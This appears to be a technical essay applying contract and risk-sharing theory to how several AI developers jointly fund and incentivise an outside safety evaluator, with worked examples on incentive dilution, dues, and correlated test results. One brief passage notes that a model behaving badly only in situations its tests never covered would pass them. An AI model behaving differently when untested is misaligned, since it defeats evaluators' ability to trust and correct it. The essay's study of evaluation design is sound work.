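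Each principal can offset what the others offer. If B pays 0.1 per unit of result, A can deduct 0.1 in its own contract and then add whatever it likes, so A in effect chooses the total. An equilibrium is therefore a total that no principal wants to change. This means the combined contract always induces the agent's effort at the lowest possible cost, so any waste from separate contracting comes from inducing the wrong amount of effort. The theory puts almost no limit on how the principals divide the gains, except that each does at least as well as it would without the agent.

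Separate offers can match the joint contract in three cases:

- The evaluator would choose what the developers jointly want even for a flat fee.
- The evaluator doesn't care which action it takes.
- The evaluator is risk-neutral.

In all three cases, developers acting together would lose nothing from being unable to observe effort. In other cases, Bernheim and Whinston prove that separate offers generally do worse than the joint contract, so the developers lose some value because effort is hidden and more because they fail to coordinate. The proof assumes that effort can be adjusted smoothly. If the evaluator instead chooses among a few distinct options and one is worth far more than the rest, separate contracts may still lead the evaluator to choose it.

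### The loss on a shared result

The loss from contracting separately can be calculated using the benchmark from the first section. There are now n risk-neutral developers. Developer i values a unit of effort at bᵢ, and these values add up to 1. Developer i offers the evaluator a fixed sum plus βᵢ times the measured result, which is the same for all developers. The slopes βᵢ add up to B. The evaluator responds only to their total, so its effort is B/c.

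Suppose developer i raises its slope by a small amount d. Effort rises by d/c, and i gains bᵢ − βᵢ on each extra unit. It also pays a larger bonus on work the evaluator was already doing, but it can recover that money by lowering its fixed sum. It cannot recover the cost of the extra risk. The evaluator's risk premium, r·B²·σ²/2, rises by r·B·σ²·d, and i has to cover all of it. Developer i therefore stops raising its slope when (bᵢ − βᵢ)/c = r·B·σ², which gives

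βᵢ = bᵢ − r·c·σ²·B.

Adding this up over all n developers gives B = 1 − n·r·c·σ²·B, and so

B = 1/(1 + n·r·c·σ²).

The joint contract has the same formula without the n. Contracting separately changes the slope as much as multiplying the evaluator's risk aversion by the number of developers would. For A, B and C, it lowers the slope from 0.5 to 0.25 and the surplus from 0.25 to 0.1875.

| Developers contracting separately | Total slope | Joint surplus |
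|---|---|---|
| 1 (or a joint contract) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.188 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.139 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.083 |

Each developer leaves the others to pay the risk premium. At a total slope of 0.25, a little more effort would bring the group 0.75 per unit, after the cost of the effort itself, and add 0.25 per unit to the risk premium, so the group would gain. But if A raises its slope to get that effort, it receives only a third of the 0.75 and pays the whole 0.25. A breaks even, so it has no reason to raise its slope, and neither do B and C. This happens even though all three want the same flaws found.

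Separate contracting loses more of the surplus when results are a poor measure of effort. With σ² = 4, it lowers the slope from 0.2 to 0.077 and the surplus from 0.1 to 0.062, a 38 percent loss of surplus instead of 25 percent.

The distribution of the developers' stakes doesn't affect the total slope, but it strongly affects the individual contracts. If a unit of effort is worth 0.6 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.1 to C, their slopes are 0.35, 0.05 and −0.15. C's negative slope is a form of insurance for the evaluator. C pays more when the result is poor, perhaps by promising follow-on work if the shared evaluation finds little. In return, the evaluator accepts a lower fixed sum from C, while A loses some of the effort its bonus was meant to buy. Banning negative slopes would raise the total slope to 0.3 and the surplus to 0.21, with A paying the entire bonus.

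Side payments among the developers do not help, because they change the individual stakes but not their sum, and only the sum enters the formula. Bernheim and Whinston make the general point that transfers agreed beforehand have no effect if the principals can still deal with the agent directly.

Even a joint contract fails if the developers can still contract separately with the evaluator. Suppose A, B and C have equal stakes and jointly offer a slope of 0.5, with each paying a third of the bonus. Each then has a reason to sell the evaluator insurance separately, at a slope of −1/12, and the three side deals together bring the total slope back down to 0.25. A joint contract therefore needs a clause that bars private deals with the evaluator over the shared result.

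### When each developer cares about its own system

In the worked example above, everyone rewards one shared result. In the better-known version, each principal has its own result. Avinash Dixit showed in 1996 that principals who independently offer linear contracts give weaker incentives than principals who collude. *Incentives for Effort* (2009), lecture notes for a course on the economics of uncertainty, derives a result of this kind for two principals and two tasks, and states that with n principals the 2 in the formula becomes n. The total slope on each task is the same as in the example above.

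If the notes' assumptions are extended to three developers, A, B and C, each valuing a unit of effort on its own system at 1, A offers the evaluator 0.75 per unit of result on A's system, more than the 0.5 in a joint contract. B and C each deduct 0.25 per unit of that same result, so the evaluator receives a net 0.25. As before, these deductions insure the evaluator against a poor result.

*Incentives for Effort* shows that this loss disappears, and the slope returns to its joint level of 0.5, if B and C cannot see A's results or may not base pay on them. The notes describe this as hard to arrange in politics, where many people see what an official achieves. It is easier in AI evaluation, where developers already insist on confidentiality. An evaluator that examines three companies' systems under three confidential contracts may face about the right incentives for the company-specific work.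 The dilution still applies to results that every payer sees, such as those from a common test suite.

Secrecy works less well if the evaluator is short of staff. The notes model this with a term that makes effort on one task raise the cost of effort on another. Suppose each unit of work for A raises the marginal cost of work for B by half a unit, and the other values stay at 1. Two developers acting together would set a slope of 0.4 on each system. If each acts alone and pays only for its own results, each sets a slope of about 0.57, and their combined surplus falls from 0.27 to 0.22. These incentives are too strong because each developer ignores that its bonus draws staff away from the other's system. METR, with its small staff and two rival clients, could face this kind of bidding if it accepted bonuses.

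### Correlated projects and the "aggregated" principal

*Principal-Agent Problem with Common Agency without Communication* (Mastrolia and Ren, 2018) extends the theory to continuous time. Its example is a beekeeper whose bees pollinate the crops of several landowners. Each owner wants the beekeeper to look after her crop but cannot see how much he does for it. She can base his pay on any of the harvests, whose random parts may be correlated.

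Each principal has an equation that tracks the value of her position over time and contains the other principals' contracts. Such systems of equations are usually very hard to solve. When all the principals are risk-neutral and don't discount the future, Mastrolia and Ren add the equations together, solve for the total value as though there were one aggregated principal, and then recover an equilibrium contract for each principal. They prove that such a solution exists under some technical conditions, though there may be other equilibria.

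Separate principals do worse than a single one, as derived above, even though they can be solved for as one, because the aggregated equation still describes principals who are reacting to one another. In the paper's two-principal example, the agent's risk aversion enters the principals' combined contract with a factor of 2. The factor disappears when Mastrolia and Ren solve for a single parent firm that owns both projects. With equally productive, uncorrelated projects, the solution is 1/(1 + 2·r·c·σ²) for separate principals and 1/(1 + r·c·σ²) for the parent firm.

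If the principals are risk-neutral, we can compute the equilibrium by adding up. Mastrolia and Ren prove that, in their example, the equilibrium involves the same effort as the parent firm's contract only if the *agent* is risk-neutral too. A, B and C are risk-neutral, but their evaluator, with r = 1, is not.

The paper also considers principals, here the developers, who want to outdo each other. A developer with an ambition of 0.2 gains 1.2 from a unit of success on its own project and loses 0.2 from a unit on its rival's. If A has this ambition, B cares only about its own system, and the other values are 1, the evaluator gives A 60 percent of its effort when results are uncorrelated and 70 percent when their correlation is 0.5. Correlated results tend to be good or bad together, which makes pay that rises with both riskier and pay that rises with the difference between them less risky.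 A developer that wants to look safer than its rival offers pay based on the difference, so it gets more of the evaluator's effort when results are correlated.

### Third parties who can repair the loss

Bernheim and Whinston suggest two remedies for principals who can't cooperate directly. One is a risk-neutral outsider who pays the principals according to the result but never deals with the agent. In the running example with equal stakes, a unit of effort is worth 1/3 to each developer. The outsider would pay each developer another 1/3 per unit of result and recover the expected cost through a fixed charge. Each developer then offers a slope of 1/6, which brings the total slope back to 0.5.

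The other remedy puts a risk-neutral intermediary between the developers and the evaluator. Each developer passes its full value per unit of result to the intermediary. The intermediary is then in the same position as the single payer in the benchmark, so it offers the evaluator 0.5.

The intermediary bears all the risk that the developers and the evaluator don't, so it needs large financial reserves. Both remedies also depend on preventing certain parties from dealing with each other directly. For example, developers who pay through an intermediary must not also contract directly with the evaluator. Some of the AI Safety Fund's grantees also work directly with its funders, so a similar fund that paid based on results would have to stop such overlaps or accept weaker incentives.

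### Who pays in the first place?

When developers pay flat fees, there is no slope to dilute, and the more pressing problem is that each may wait for the others to pay. This problem would arise even if everyone could see the evaluator's effort, so assume for now that they can. As in the benchmark, the group should then buy one unit for 0.5, which leaves a surplus of 0.5.

If A, B and C have equal stakes and each gives whatever it likes to a common pot, they stop when further effort would cost more per unit than the 1/3 it is worth to each of them. They buy a third of a unit in total, and the surplus is 0.28. With stakes of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, A buys 0.6 units by itself. B and C add nothing, because further effort would cost more than it is worth to either of them. A pays 0.18 and has a net benefit of 0.18. B and C pay nothing and get benefits of 0.18 and 0.06.

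*Assessed dues* solve the problem by making every member pay a set share. Setting shares in proportion to stakes has the advantage that all members want the same amount of testing. With equal shares, A would vote for 1.8 units, B for 0.9 and C for 0.3. But B and C would refuse proportional dues if they could, because their net benefits would be 0.15 and 0.05, less than they get by letting A pay. Dues of 0.39, 0.10 and 0.01 would leave all three better off than voluntary giving does, so a small developer can bargain for a very small bill if it knows that a large one will fund the work regardless. An organisation modelled on FINRA could ignore such objections if membership were compulsory, but the planned Standards Authority is a private venture and would have to persuade its members to pay.

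*Matching* increases the effect of each contribution. With equal stakes, a funder who adds two dollars to every dollar from a developer brings the group to the full unit but pays two thirds of the total. With unequal stakes, the match only has to influence A's contribution. The funder pays 0.20, A pays 0.30, and B and C still pay nothing. A government could finance the match, or the developers could promise to match one another, but those promises would have to be binding.

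A *minimum-funding threshold* returns all the pledges unless they reach the target. This makes each pledge decisive. If A, B and C have equal stakes, each pledges a sixth, and one withdraws, none of them gets the evaluation. But a developer gains nothing by pledging if it expects the others not to, so the scheme can fail if developers doubt that the others will pledge. Pledges also depend on what developers expect to happen if the target is missed. If B's benefit is 0.3 and it expects A to fund a smaller evaluation after a failure, B will pledge at most 0.12. The three could still reach the target in this example, because A would pledge up to 0.42 and C up to 0.04.

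| Funding rule | Effort with equal stakes | Effort with stakes of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary gifts | 0.33 | 0.6, paid for by A | Nothing |
| Assessed dues | 1 | 1 | A way to make members pay |
| Matching | 1, with a two-for-one match | 1, with a two-for-three match | A funder, or binding promises |
| Threshold | 1 if it succeeds | 1 if it succeeds | Confidence that others will pledge |

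A more flexible pledge would name a different sum for each amount of testing. In *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) study bidders who make such lists of offers under complete information. They show that the action chosen is always efficient, at least in an appealing subset of the equilibria. Developers who can see what an evaluator does may therefore coordinate quite well without a joint contract, provided that their payments depend on the amount of testing.

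### When the parties know less

The dilution formula assumes linear pay and a known, normal distribution of results. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) gives a reason to keep linear pay when the distribution is unknown. In Zuo's model, the principal knows the average result of each level of effort but nothing else about the distribution, and judges a contract by its worst case. For any contract, some linear contract has a worst case at least as good, because the expected value of linear pay depends only on the average result. Zuo extends this to common agency, showing that for any set of contracts the principals use, a set of linear contracts with fixed sums improves every principal's worst case.

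That partly fits evaluation, because nobody knows the odds of a rare, severe finding. But knowing the average result is also a strong assumption when the number of flaws in a system is unknown. Zuo's agent is risk-neutral, so his model omits the risk premium that separate developers leave for one another to pay. His theorem supports the form of the contracts but does not imply that separately chosen slopes will add up to the right total.

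Developers may also not know the evaluator's strengths or costs. It might be much better at testing for cyberattacks than for deception, or have cheaper staff than it admits. *Decomposing Common Agency* (Feng, 2026) studies this kind of hidden information rather than hidden effort. Each principal (here, a developer) offers a menu, such as a short review at one price and a long one at another, and the agent (the evaluator) picks one item from each menu. Developer A's best menu depends on developer B's, because what the evaluator can earn from B affects what it will accept from A. Feng combines the other developers' offers into a single description of the evaluator's preferences, which turns A's problem into an ordinary one with a single principal. Each developer's solution still depends on the other's menu, but can be worked out with standard tools.

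The menus that are best for each developer separately may not form an equilibrium together. The evaluator may be indifferent between two combinations of jobs when A needs it to choose one and B needs it to choose the other. Feng gives an example of this problem and a condition that rules it out. His main results also assume that each developer cares only about its own outcome and the evaluator's type. The results therefore suit three confidential reviews of three systems better than a shared search for common flaws, which would need further assumptions about how the evaluator chooses.

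Finally, developers may not know one another's stakes. If dues are proportional to stakes, A has a reason to claim that the evaluation is worth 0.3 to it instead of 0.6. *BROCADE* (Shi, Lavi and Zhang, 2026) addresses this problem with a broker who collects money from several principals and pays several agents for a joint project that either succeeds or fails. The principals tell the broker how much they value the project, and the broker's rules must ensure that each principal does best by telling the truth, whatever the others say. The broker can also exclude a principal from the benefits.

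If the broker doesn't have to break even, it can guarantee a fixed fraction of what it could achieve by spending the principals' entire combined value on the agents, but it may pay out more than it collects. If it must break even, no deterministic rule can guarantee any fraction of that ideal, even with two agents, and random rules do worse as the number of agents grows. The paper gets a better guarantee only by comparing the broker with a more modest ideal. Its rule for that case randomly divides the principals into two groups and uses one group's bids to set a toll for the other, so that no principal's bid affects its own toll. This guarantee weakens slowly, with the logarithm of the number of principals.

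These results assume that the broker has no interests of its own, that everyone knows the agents' costs and how their work affects the chance of success, and that the agents settle on the equilibrium that is best for the principals. The guarantees describe how losses grow in large groups, so they are not very informative about three developers. Still, the results suggest that an evaluation fund relying on honest statements of value may need an outside subsidy. Exclusion can also do harm that the model leaves out. If a fund withholds a newly found weakness from C because C didn't pay, the same weakness may remain in C's system.

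## How should developers with different risk attitudes share the risk?

The calculations for separate contracts treated A, B and C as risk-neutral. That is a reasonable approximation for an evaluator's fee if the developers are large. But an evaluation can also delay a product or lead to a lawsuit, and those risks are big enough for risk aversion to matter. Under the standard theory, each developer should carry a share of the risk proportional to its risk tolerance, and a fixed payment can then determine how much each pays on average.

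### What a developer stands to lose

The fee is uncertain if pay depends on results or if the work overruns. A severe finding just before a launch can delay it. If the developer releases the model anyway, the evaluator's report may become evidence against the developer in court, and a bad public report can drive away customers.

Developers can pool fees and legal costs, and they could compensate a company for a damaged reputation even though they can't transfer the damage itself. Compensation for delay is legally delicate because if B and C pay A when its release slips, they may appear to be paying a rival to stay out of the market.

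Under the CARA formula, a party with risk tolerance τ would pay up to variance/(2τ) to avoid a risk. *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* (Smith, 2004) cites a consultants' rule of thumb that a company's tolerance is about 20 percent of its market value. A developer worth $100 billion would then have a tolerance of $20 billion, so it would just about accept an even chance of winning $20 billion or losing $10 billion. If its evaluation bill has a standard deviation of $10 million, it would pay up to $2,500 to remove the uncertainty, which is negligible. For a delay or lawsuit with a standard deviation of $5 billion, it would pay up to $625 million. A start-up worth $500 million would pay up to $500,000 to remove the uncertainty in the same evaluation bill.

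### Why attitudes differ

A company may avoid risk even if its owners don't mind it. Smith lists several reasons, including the costs of bankruptcy, the company's reputation with customers, and the price of raising outside money after a loss. A developer with large cash reserves can therefore tolerate more risk than one that has to raise money next year. A developer that depends on one product can also tolerate less risk, because a delayed model could ruin it but would do less harm to a company that also sells advertising and cloud computing.

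A company's risk tolerance should also depend on who owns it. A shareholder who owns a fraction s of a company bears only that fraction of its risks, and so wants the company to act as if its tolerance were the shareholder's own divided by s. An investor with a tolerance of $20,000 who owns a ten-millionth of a developer wants it to have a tolerance of $200 billion, while a founder with a tolerance of $100 million who owns a fifth of it wants only $500 million. Smith proves that a company acting for its shareholders should have a tolerance between the lowest and highest that they want for it. He concludes that large companies with diversified shareholders should accept much more risk than the rules of thumb imply.

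Real companies may tolerate less risk than the rules of thumb suggest. Smith cites a study of oil and gas companies whose investments implied much lower risk tolerances, which didn't rise in proportion to company size. Nobody seems to have estimated the risk tolerances of AI developers, so those of A, B and C are illustrative.

### Borch's rule

Karl Borch studied how insurance companies trade risks with one another. His rule describes the divisions of a risk that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other division would make one party better off without making another worse off. Suppose the developers share an uncertain amount x, and developer i receives yᵢ(x). Every Pareto optimal division maximises some weighted sum of the developers' expected utilities, with a weight kᵢ for each developer. At every outcome x, an extra dollar must then add the same weighted utility whoever receives it:

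kᵢ·uᵢ′(yᵢ(x)) = λ(x) for every developer i.

Here uᵢ′ is the utility that developer i gets from one more dollar, and λ(x) is the common value. If the rule fails, two developers can both gain from a trade. For example, C might value an extra dollar in a bad year, compared with one in a good year, more than A does. A could then pay C in bad years in return for money in good years.

With CARA preferences, uᵢ′(y) = exp(−y/τᵢ)/τᵢ. Taking logarithms and writing aᵢ for ln(kᵢ/τᵢ) gives

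yᵢ(x) = τᵢ·aᵢ − τᵢ·ln λ(x).

The payments must add up to x. Adding the equations together, with T for the sum of the tolerances, gives −ln λ(x) = (x − Στⱼ·aⱼ)/T. Putting this back into each developer's equation leaves

yᵢ(x) = (τᵢ/T)·x + tᵢ,

where the tᵢ are fixed sums that add up to zero. Each developer therefore bears a fraction τᵢ/T of the risk, whatever the weights. Aase (2022), in *Optimal Risk Sharing in Society*, reviews this theory and stresses its mutuality principle. Everyone's payment depends only on the pooled total, so all the members gain in good outcomes and lose in bad ones.

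In his 1968 theory of syndicates, Robert Wilson studied when a group that makes a joint decision under uncertainty and shares the payoff decides as a single party would. CARA members who agree on the odds do so. If x has variance V, developer i's risk premium is (τᵢ/T)²·V/(2τᵢ), and these premiums add up to V/(2T). That is the premium of a single party with tolerance T, so the group's tolerance is the sum of its members' tolerances. *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) corrected Wilson's main result for groups whose members disagree about the odds.

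Developers A, B and C have risk aversions of 1, 2 and 4, so their risk tolerances are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The table shows what a risk with variance 1 costs them.

| | A | B | C | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Cost with equal shares | 0.056 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.389 |
| Share by tolerance | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 1 |
| Cost with shares by tolerance | 0.163 | 0.082 | 0.041 | 0.286 |

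C takes a seventh of the risk, although it is four times as risk-averse as A. The cost of bearing a risk rises with the square of the share, so a small share costs even a cautious developer little. If C left and A and B carried all the risk, the total cost would rise to 0.333.

### Sharing the cost separately

Without compensation, A would refuse to move from equal shares to shares based on risk tolerance, because its cost would nearly triple. A would lose 0.108 while B and C together would gain 0.211, so B and C could compensate A and still keep a net gain of 0.103. To divide that gain equally among the three, C would pay 0.142 to A and 0.005 to B, a total of 0.147.

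These side payments are the fixed sums tᵢ in the formula. They also let developers split the expected bill in different proportions from any overrun or saving. Suppose A, B and C expect a bill of 3 and agree to pay 1 each. If the bill comes to 3.7, A pays 1.4, B pays 1.2 and C pays 1.1. Each pays 1 on average, but A bears four sevenths of the risk.

Borch's rule does not determine the fixed sums. In *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, Borch (1962) found that participants who take the market price of risk as given generally do not reach a Pareto optimum, so they have to negotiate. In *Optimal Risk Exchanges*, Buhlmann and Jewell (1979) object that this approach doesn't lead to a unique agreement and may require substantial side payments. They add a fairness condition to narrow the choice.

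Fixed payments between the developers don't change the evaluator's effort or the efficient risk shares. Ogaku (2025), in *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu*, proves that a division is efficient exactly when it maximises the sum of the members' certainty equivalents, and payments between members cancel out of that sum. This argument requires risk attitudes that don't depend on wealth.

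It also needs payments that the parties can set independently of the risk. Escobar and Chong (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Centralized Risk Sharing with Multiple Agents*, study an insurer that calculates each customer's premium from the risk the customer transfers. If an evaluation fund charged C by such a formula, it could not change C's share of the cost without also changing C's share of the risk.

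### The joint contract with the evaluator

If the developers share their part of the risk by tolerance, they act in the contract with the evaluator as one party with risk aversion R = 1/T. The joint surplus from the one-payer benchmark then gains a second risk premium, for the fraction 1 − β of the result that the group keeps:

e − c·e²/2 − r·β²σ²/2 − R·(1 − β)²σ²/2.

Substituting the evaluator's effort, β/c, and setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

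1/c − β/c − r·β·σ² + R·(1 − β)·σ² = 0,

and so

β = (1 + c·R·σ²)/(1 + c·(r + R)·σ²).

When R = 0, this is the formula for a risk-neutral payer. For A, B and C, R is 1/1.75, or 0.571, and the slope rises from 0.5 to 0.611. The evaluator bears 0.611 of the result, A 0.222, B 0.111 and C 0.056.

Part of the evaluator's share serves to spread risk rather than to motivate effort. Martin and Réveillac (2019), in *Analysis of the Risk-Sharing Principal-Agent problem through the Reverse-Hölder inequality*, derive the best contract between a CARA payer and a CARA worker whose effort the payer can see. Its slope is R/(r + R), which is 0.364 in the example. Borch's rule would give the evaluator the same share if it were a fourth member of the syndicate, with a tolerance of 1 out of a total of 2.75. Hidden effort adds the remaining 0.247. As results become noisier, the slope falls towards 0.364 instead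 of zero, because the evaluator can still usefully bear risk when pay has little effect on its effort.

A more cautious group gives the evaluator a larger share of the risk because it is less willing to bear the rest. If A were the only payer, the slope would be 0.667, and if C were, it would be 0.833. Adding members increases the group's risk tolerance and lowers the slope, to 0.625 for A and B together and to 0.524 for ten developers like A, assuming a unit of effort remains worth 1 to the group as a whole. For groups of identical members, *Robust Optimal Risk Sharing and Risk Premia in Expanding Pools* (2016) proves that equal shares are optimal, apart from cash transfers, and that pooling reduces the risk premium. Dividing the risk badly raises the slope, as greater caution does. If A, B and C split the risk equally, the best slope would be 0.64.

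These results assume that the noise in x affects the value of the evaluation. That fits an evaluator who finds a serious flaw by luck, because a lucky find protects users as well as a skilful one. But the noise may instead come from the measurement, as when a grader mistakes trivial flaws for serious ones. The group then gets the value e for certain and only its payment is uncertain, so both sides want a smaller bonus. The formula becomes β = 1/(1 + c·(r + R)·σ²), which gives 0.389 in the example. Greater caution among the developers can therefore raise or lower the slope, depending on where the noise comes from.

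When a multibillion-dollar company hires a small nonprofit, R is tiny compared with r, and neither correction to the risk-neutral slope matters much. The corrections matter more for small developers and in split testing, where a developer does the testing. Suppose one of A, B and C tests on behalf of all three, and they have equal stakes in the result and are equally good at testing. The joint formula then gives the tester's total share of the result, including its own stake of one third.

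| Tester | Best total share | Pay slope from the other two | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.29 | −0.04 | −0.09 |

Developer A should do the test and earn a substantial bonus. If C does it, C's own stake already exposes it to slightly more risk than is ideal, so the others should insure C against some of that risk. The group would do better to skip the test than to have C do it. Expertise could easily outweigh risk attitude in choosing the tester, but paying every tester the same bonus would suit none of them very well.

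### Equal dues, revenue or risk tolerance?

Funds usually set dues by a simple rule, and often apply the same percentages to the expected bill and to any overrun. When they do, the rule also determines who bears the risk.

| Rule | Shares of A, B and C | Cost of a risk with variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal dues | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.389 |
| By revenue, if A earns most | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.290 |
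| By revenue, if C earns most | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.815 |
| By risk tolerance | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 0.286 |

Setting dues by revenue works almost as well as setting them by risk tolerance when the company with the most revenue is also the most tolerant of risk. Rules of thumb that tie risk tolerance to company size suggest this is often the case. An exception would be if C had high revenue but tolerated little risk because it depended on one product and a lot of borrowed money. Revenue-based dues would then cost the group far more than equal dues.

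Auditors can check a developer's revenue but not its risk tolerance, so dues based on risk tolerance give every developer a reason to exaggerate its caution. If A claimed a tolerance of 0.5, its share would fall from 0.57 to 0.40 and its cost of risk from 0.163 to 0.08, while the group's cost would rise to 0.32.

The fund could instead pay developers for bearing risk. If it paid 0.571 for the whole risk, and proportionately for any part of it, A would choose to take four sevenths, B two sevenths and C one seventh, and none of them would have to declare its risk tolerance. The fund would still have to find the right price, though, and with only three members, each might offer to take on less risk to push the price up.

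A sensible compromise is to divide the expected bill by revenue and share overruns according to a negotiated estimate of each member's risk tolerance. Large developers paying ordinary fees don't need even this much detail, because the risk costs them so little. Members may also care about fairness for its own sake. Eliashberg and Winkler (1981), in *Risk Sharing and Group Decision Making*, derive sharing rules for groups whose members care about everyone's payoff as well as their own. If C resented paying less than A, or A resented paying more, equal dues might be worth their extra cost.

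### Letting the developers price the shares

Insurance groups often settle their shares in writing. Ogaku gives the example of the International Group of P&I Clubs, a group of mutual insurers of shipowners' liabilities that renews its pooling agreement every year. Ogaku proposes a procedure that leads members to efficient shares without requiring them to agree on the shares beforehand. It extends a mechanism that Echenique and Núñez introduced in *Price & Choose* (2022). In that mechanism, one player sets a price for each option, with the prices adding up to zero, and the other chooses an option and pays its price.

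Suppose A and C can divide a risk with variance 1 in only two ways. An equal split costs A 0.125 and C 0.5. An 80–20 split, with A taking 80%, matches their risk tolerances and costs A 0.32 and C 0.08, so its total cost is lower. A moves first, offering to charge C 0.21 for the 80–20 split or pay C 0.21 for the equal split. C is 0.29 worse off either way, so it is indifferent between them. A prefers the 80–20 split and could make C prefer it too with a tiny discount, so in equilibrium C chooses it.

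With three developers, A would post prices for B, B would post prices for C, and C would choose. Ogaku proves that, even when the menu has infinitely many options, every equilibrium of this game produces an efficient division, and each efficient division results from some equilibrium. In one of Ogaku's examples, three members share a catastrophic loss, and the efficient shares are again τᵢ/T. Tolerance in this example refers to differences in expected loss between stress scenarios, not to ordinary variance.

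The first mover takes the whole gain from choosing well. In the example, A bears a net cost of 0.11 if it goes first and 0.22 if C does. Ogaku auctions the first place and gives the winning bid to the other members, which divides the gain equally. Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Pricing Mechanisms for Surplus Division*, instead let the second player reject the prices and choose any option for free. C could then insist on the 80–20 split, so the advantage passes to the last mover, and they suggest setting the order at random or by bidding. Under Ogaku's procedure, each member's payoff also depends on how the rules weight the options on the menu, so developers might argue about the menu instead of the shares.

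The developers must commit to the procedure and the menu in advance. They must also know one another's risk tolerances and beliefs about the odds, and know that everyone else knows them. A fund's administrator doesn't need this information, which is the procedure's main attraction. But rivals rarely know one another's risk tolerances and have reasons to hide their own. Funaki and colleagues cite an experiment in which both their mechanism and the original usually led to efficient choices, but the experiment involved only two players and two options.

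Misjudging a rival's risk tolerance can be expensive. If A thinks C is twice as risk-averse as it is, A sets the prices at 0.42 instead of 0.21. C then takes the 0.42 and chooses the equal split. The group's cost of risk is 0.625 instead of 0.4, and A ends up 0.545 worse off, more than the 0.5 it would have cost A to bear the whole risk alone.

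## How do correlated results change the contract?

A shared evaluation usually produces several results, because the evaluator tests models from A, B and C or runs several tests on each. If the errors in those results are independent, they partly cancel, and the developers can safely tie more of the evaluator's pay to the average. Extra results help much less if the errors are correlated. In the running example, three independent results raise the best pay slope from 0.5 to 0.75, while three results with identical errors leave it at 0.5. Losses can also be correlated, since one accident at a shared evaluator can hurt all its clients.

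### Where the correlation comes from

Similar models can produce similar errors. If the models of A, B and C all happen to lack a certain flaw, an evaluator who searches for it diligently will find nothing in any of them and look idle each time. When language models grade the tests or search for flaws, a second model that checks the first may make the same mistakes if the two are similar.

A shared test method misses the same problems wherever the evaluator uses it. After four accidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that its pre-release tests had never included an exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether it was a simulation. Any model that behaves badly only in that situation would have passed those tests.

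A shared evaluator or test environment can spoil results even when the models and methods differ. For example, one wrong network setting affects every test that runs on that network.

Each source of shared error adds to the correlation between results. To compare remedies, suppose with invented figures that each result's error has a variance of 1, of which 0.2 comes from similarities between the models, 0.2 from the test method, 0.1 from the environment, and 0.5 from chance specific to that result. The first three parts are shared, so the correlation between two results is their sum divided by the total variance, which is 0.5.

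### What averaging can remove

Suppose the evaluator makes one effort, e, and each of n results equals e plus an error with variance σ². Any two errors have correlation ρ, so their covariance is ρσ². The variance of the sum is n variances plus n(n − 1) covariances. Dividing by n² gives

variance of the average = σ²·(1 + (n − 1)·ρ)/n.

The right-hand side also equals ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. Adding results shrinks only the second term. At a correlation of 0.5, the variance with a thousand results would still be just over half the variance with one.

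This formula is standard statistics. To get the best slope for risk-neutral developers, put the variance of the average into the one-payer benchmark in place of σ². With r, c and σ² all equal to 1, the results are:

| Correlation | Variance of the average of three | Best slope | Joint surplus | Limit of the slope with many results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.667 |
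| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

If another test's only purpose is to measure effort, the developers should pay no more for it than it adds to the surplus. A second result adds 0.083 if it is independent of the first, 0.036 if the two have a correlation of 0.5, and nothing if the correlation is 1. A more expensive test may still be worth buying for what it reveals about the model.

The formula assumes that errors average zero. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) make a similar point about markets in which AI systems shop for people. The systems' mistakes do not distort prices if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average zero. If every safety test overstates the models' safety by the same amount, the developers can adjust the evaluator's fixed fee to account for it, provided they know the amount. An unknown shared error acts as common noise, which averaging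 the results does not reduce.

The formula also assumes that one evaluator's effort drives all the results. If three evaluators each run one test, the average result is a poor basis for paying any of them, although comparing their results may help remove shared noise.

### Weighting unequal results

The developers don't have to weight all results equally. If pay is β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, the evaluator's effort depends only on the sum of the two slopes, so the developers should divide that sum in the way that makes pay least risky. The fraction that goes on the first result is

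w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two errors, and the second result gets the remaining weight. When the errors are independent, each result's weight is inversely proportional to the variance of its error. The table shows the weights for a careful test with variance 1 and a rough test with variance 4.

| Correlation | Weight on the careful test | Weight on the rough test | Variance of the weighted result |
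|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.8 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the rough test adds no information about effort once the careful test's result is known, because the rough result is statistically equivalent to the careful result plus unrelated noise. The size of the loss in Holmström's insurance example likewise adds no information about effort.

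At a correlation of 0.8, the rough test becomes useful again as a measure of the shared error, and subtracting a third of its result cancels part of that error. But a contract with a negative weight on the rough test would pay the evaluator more for doing it badly. Ignoring the rough test avoids this problem and reduces surplus by only 0.028.

Adding a near-copy of a test can make the measure used to set pay noisier. Suppose the evaluator runs two versions of one test, whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, and a third test whose errors are unrelated to theirs. Each test's error has variance 1. If pay depends on the simple average of the three results, the error in that average has variance 0.511. Dropping one of the two versions would lower it to 0.5.

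The best weights are about 0.26 on each version and 0.47 on the unrelated test, which give a variance of 0.474. Treating the two versions as one test, with weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, gives almost the same variance, 0.475, and does not require a precise estimate of the correlation, which few developers would have enough data to make.

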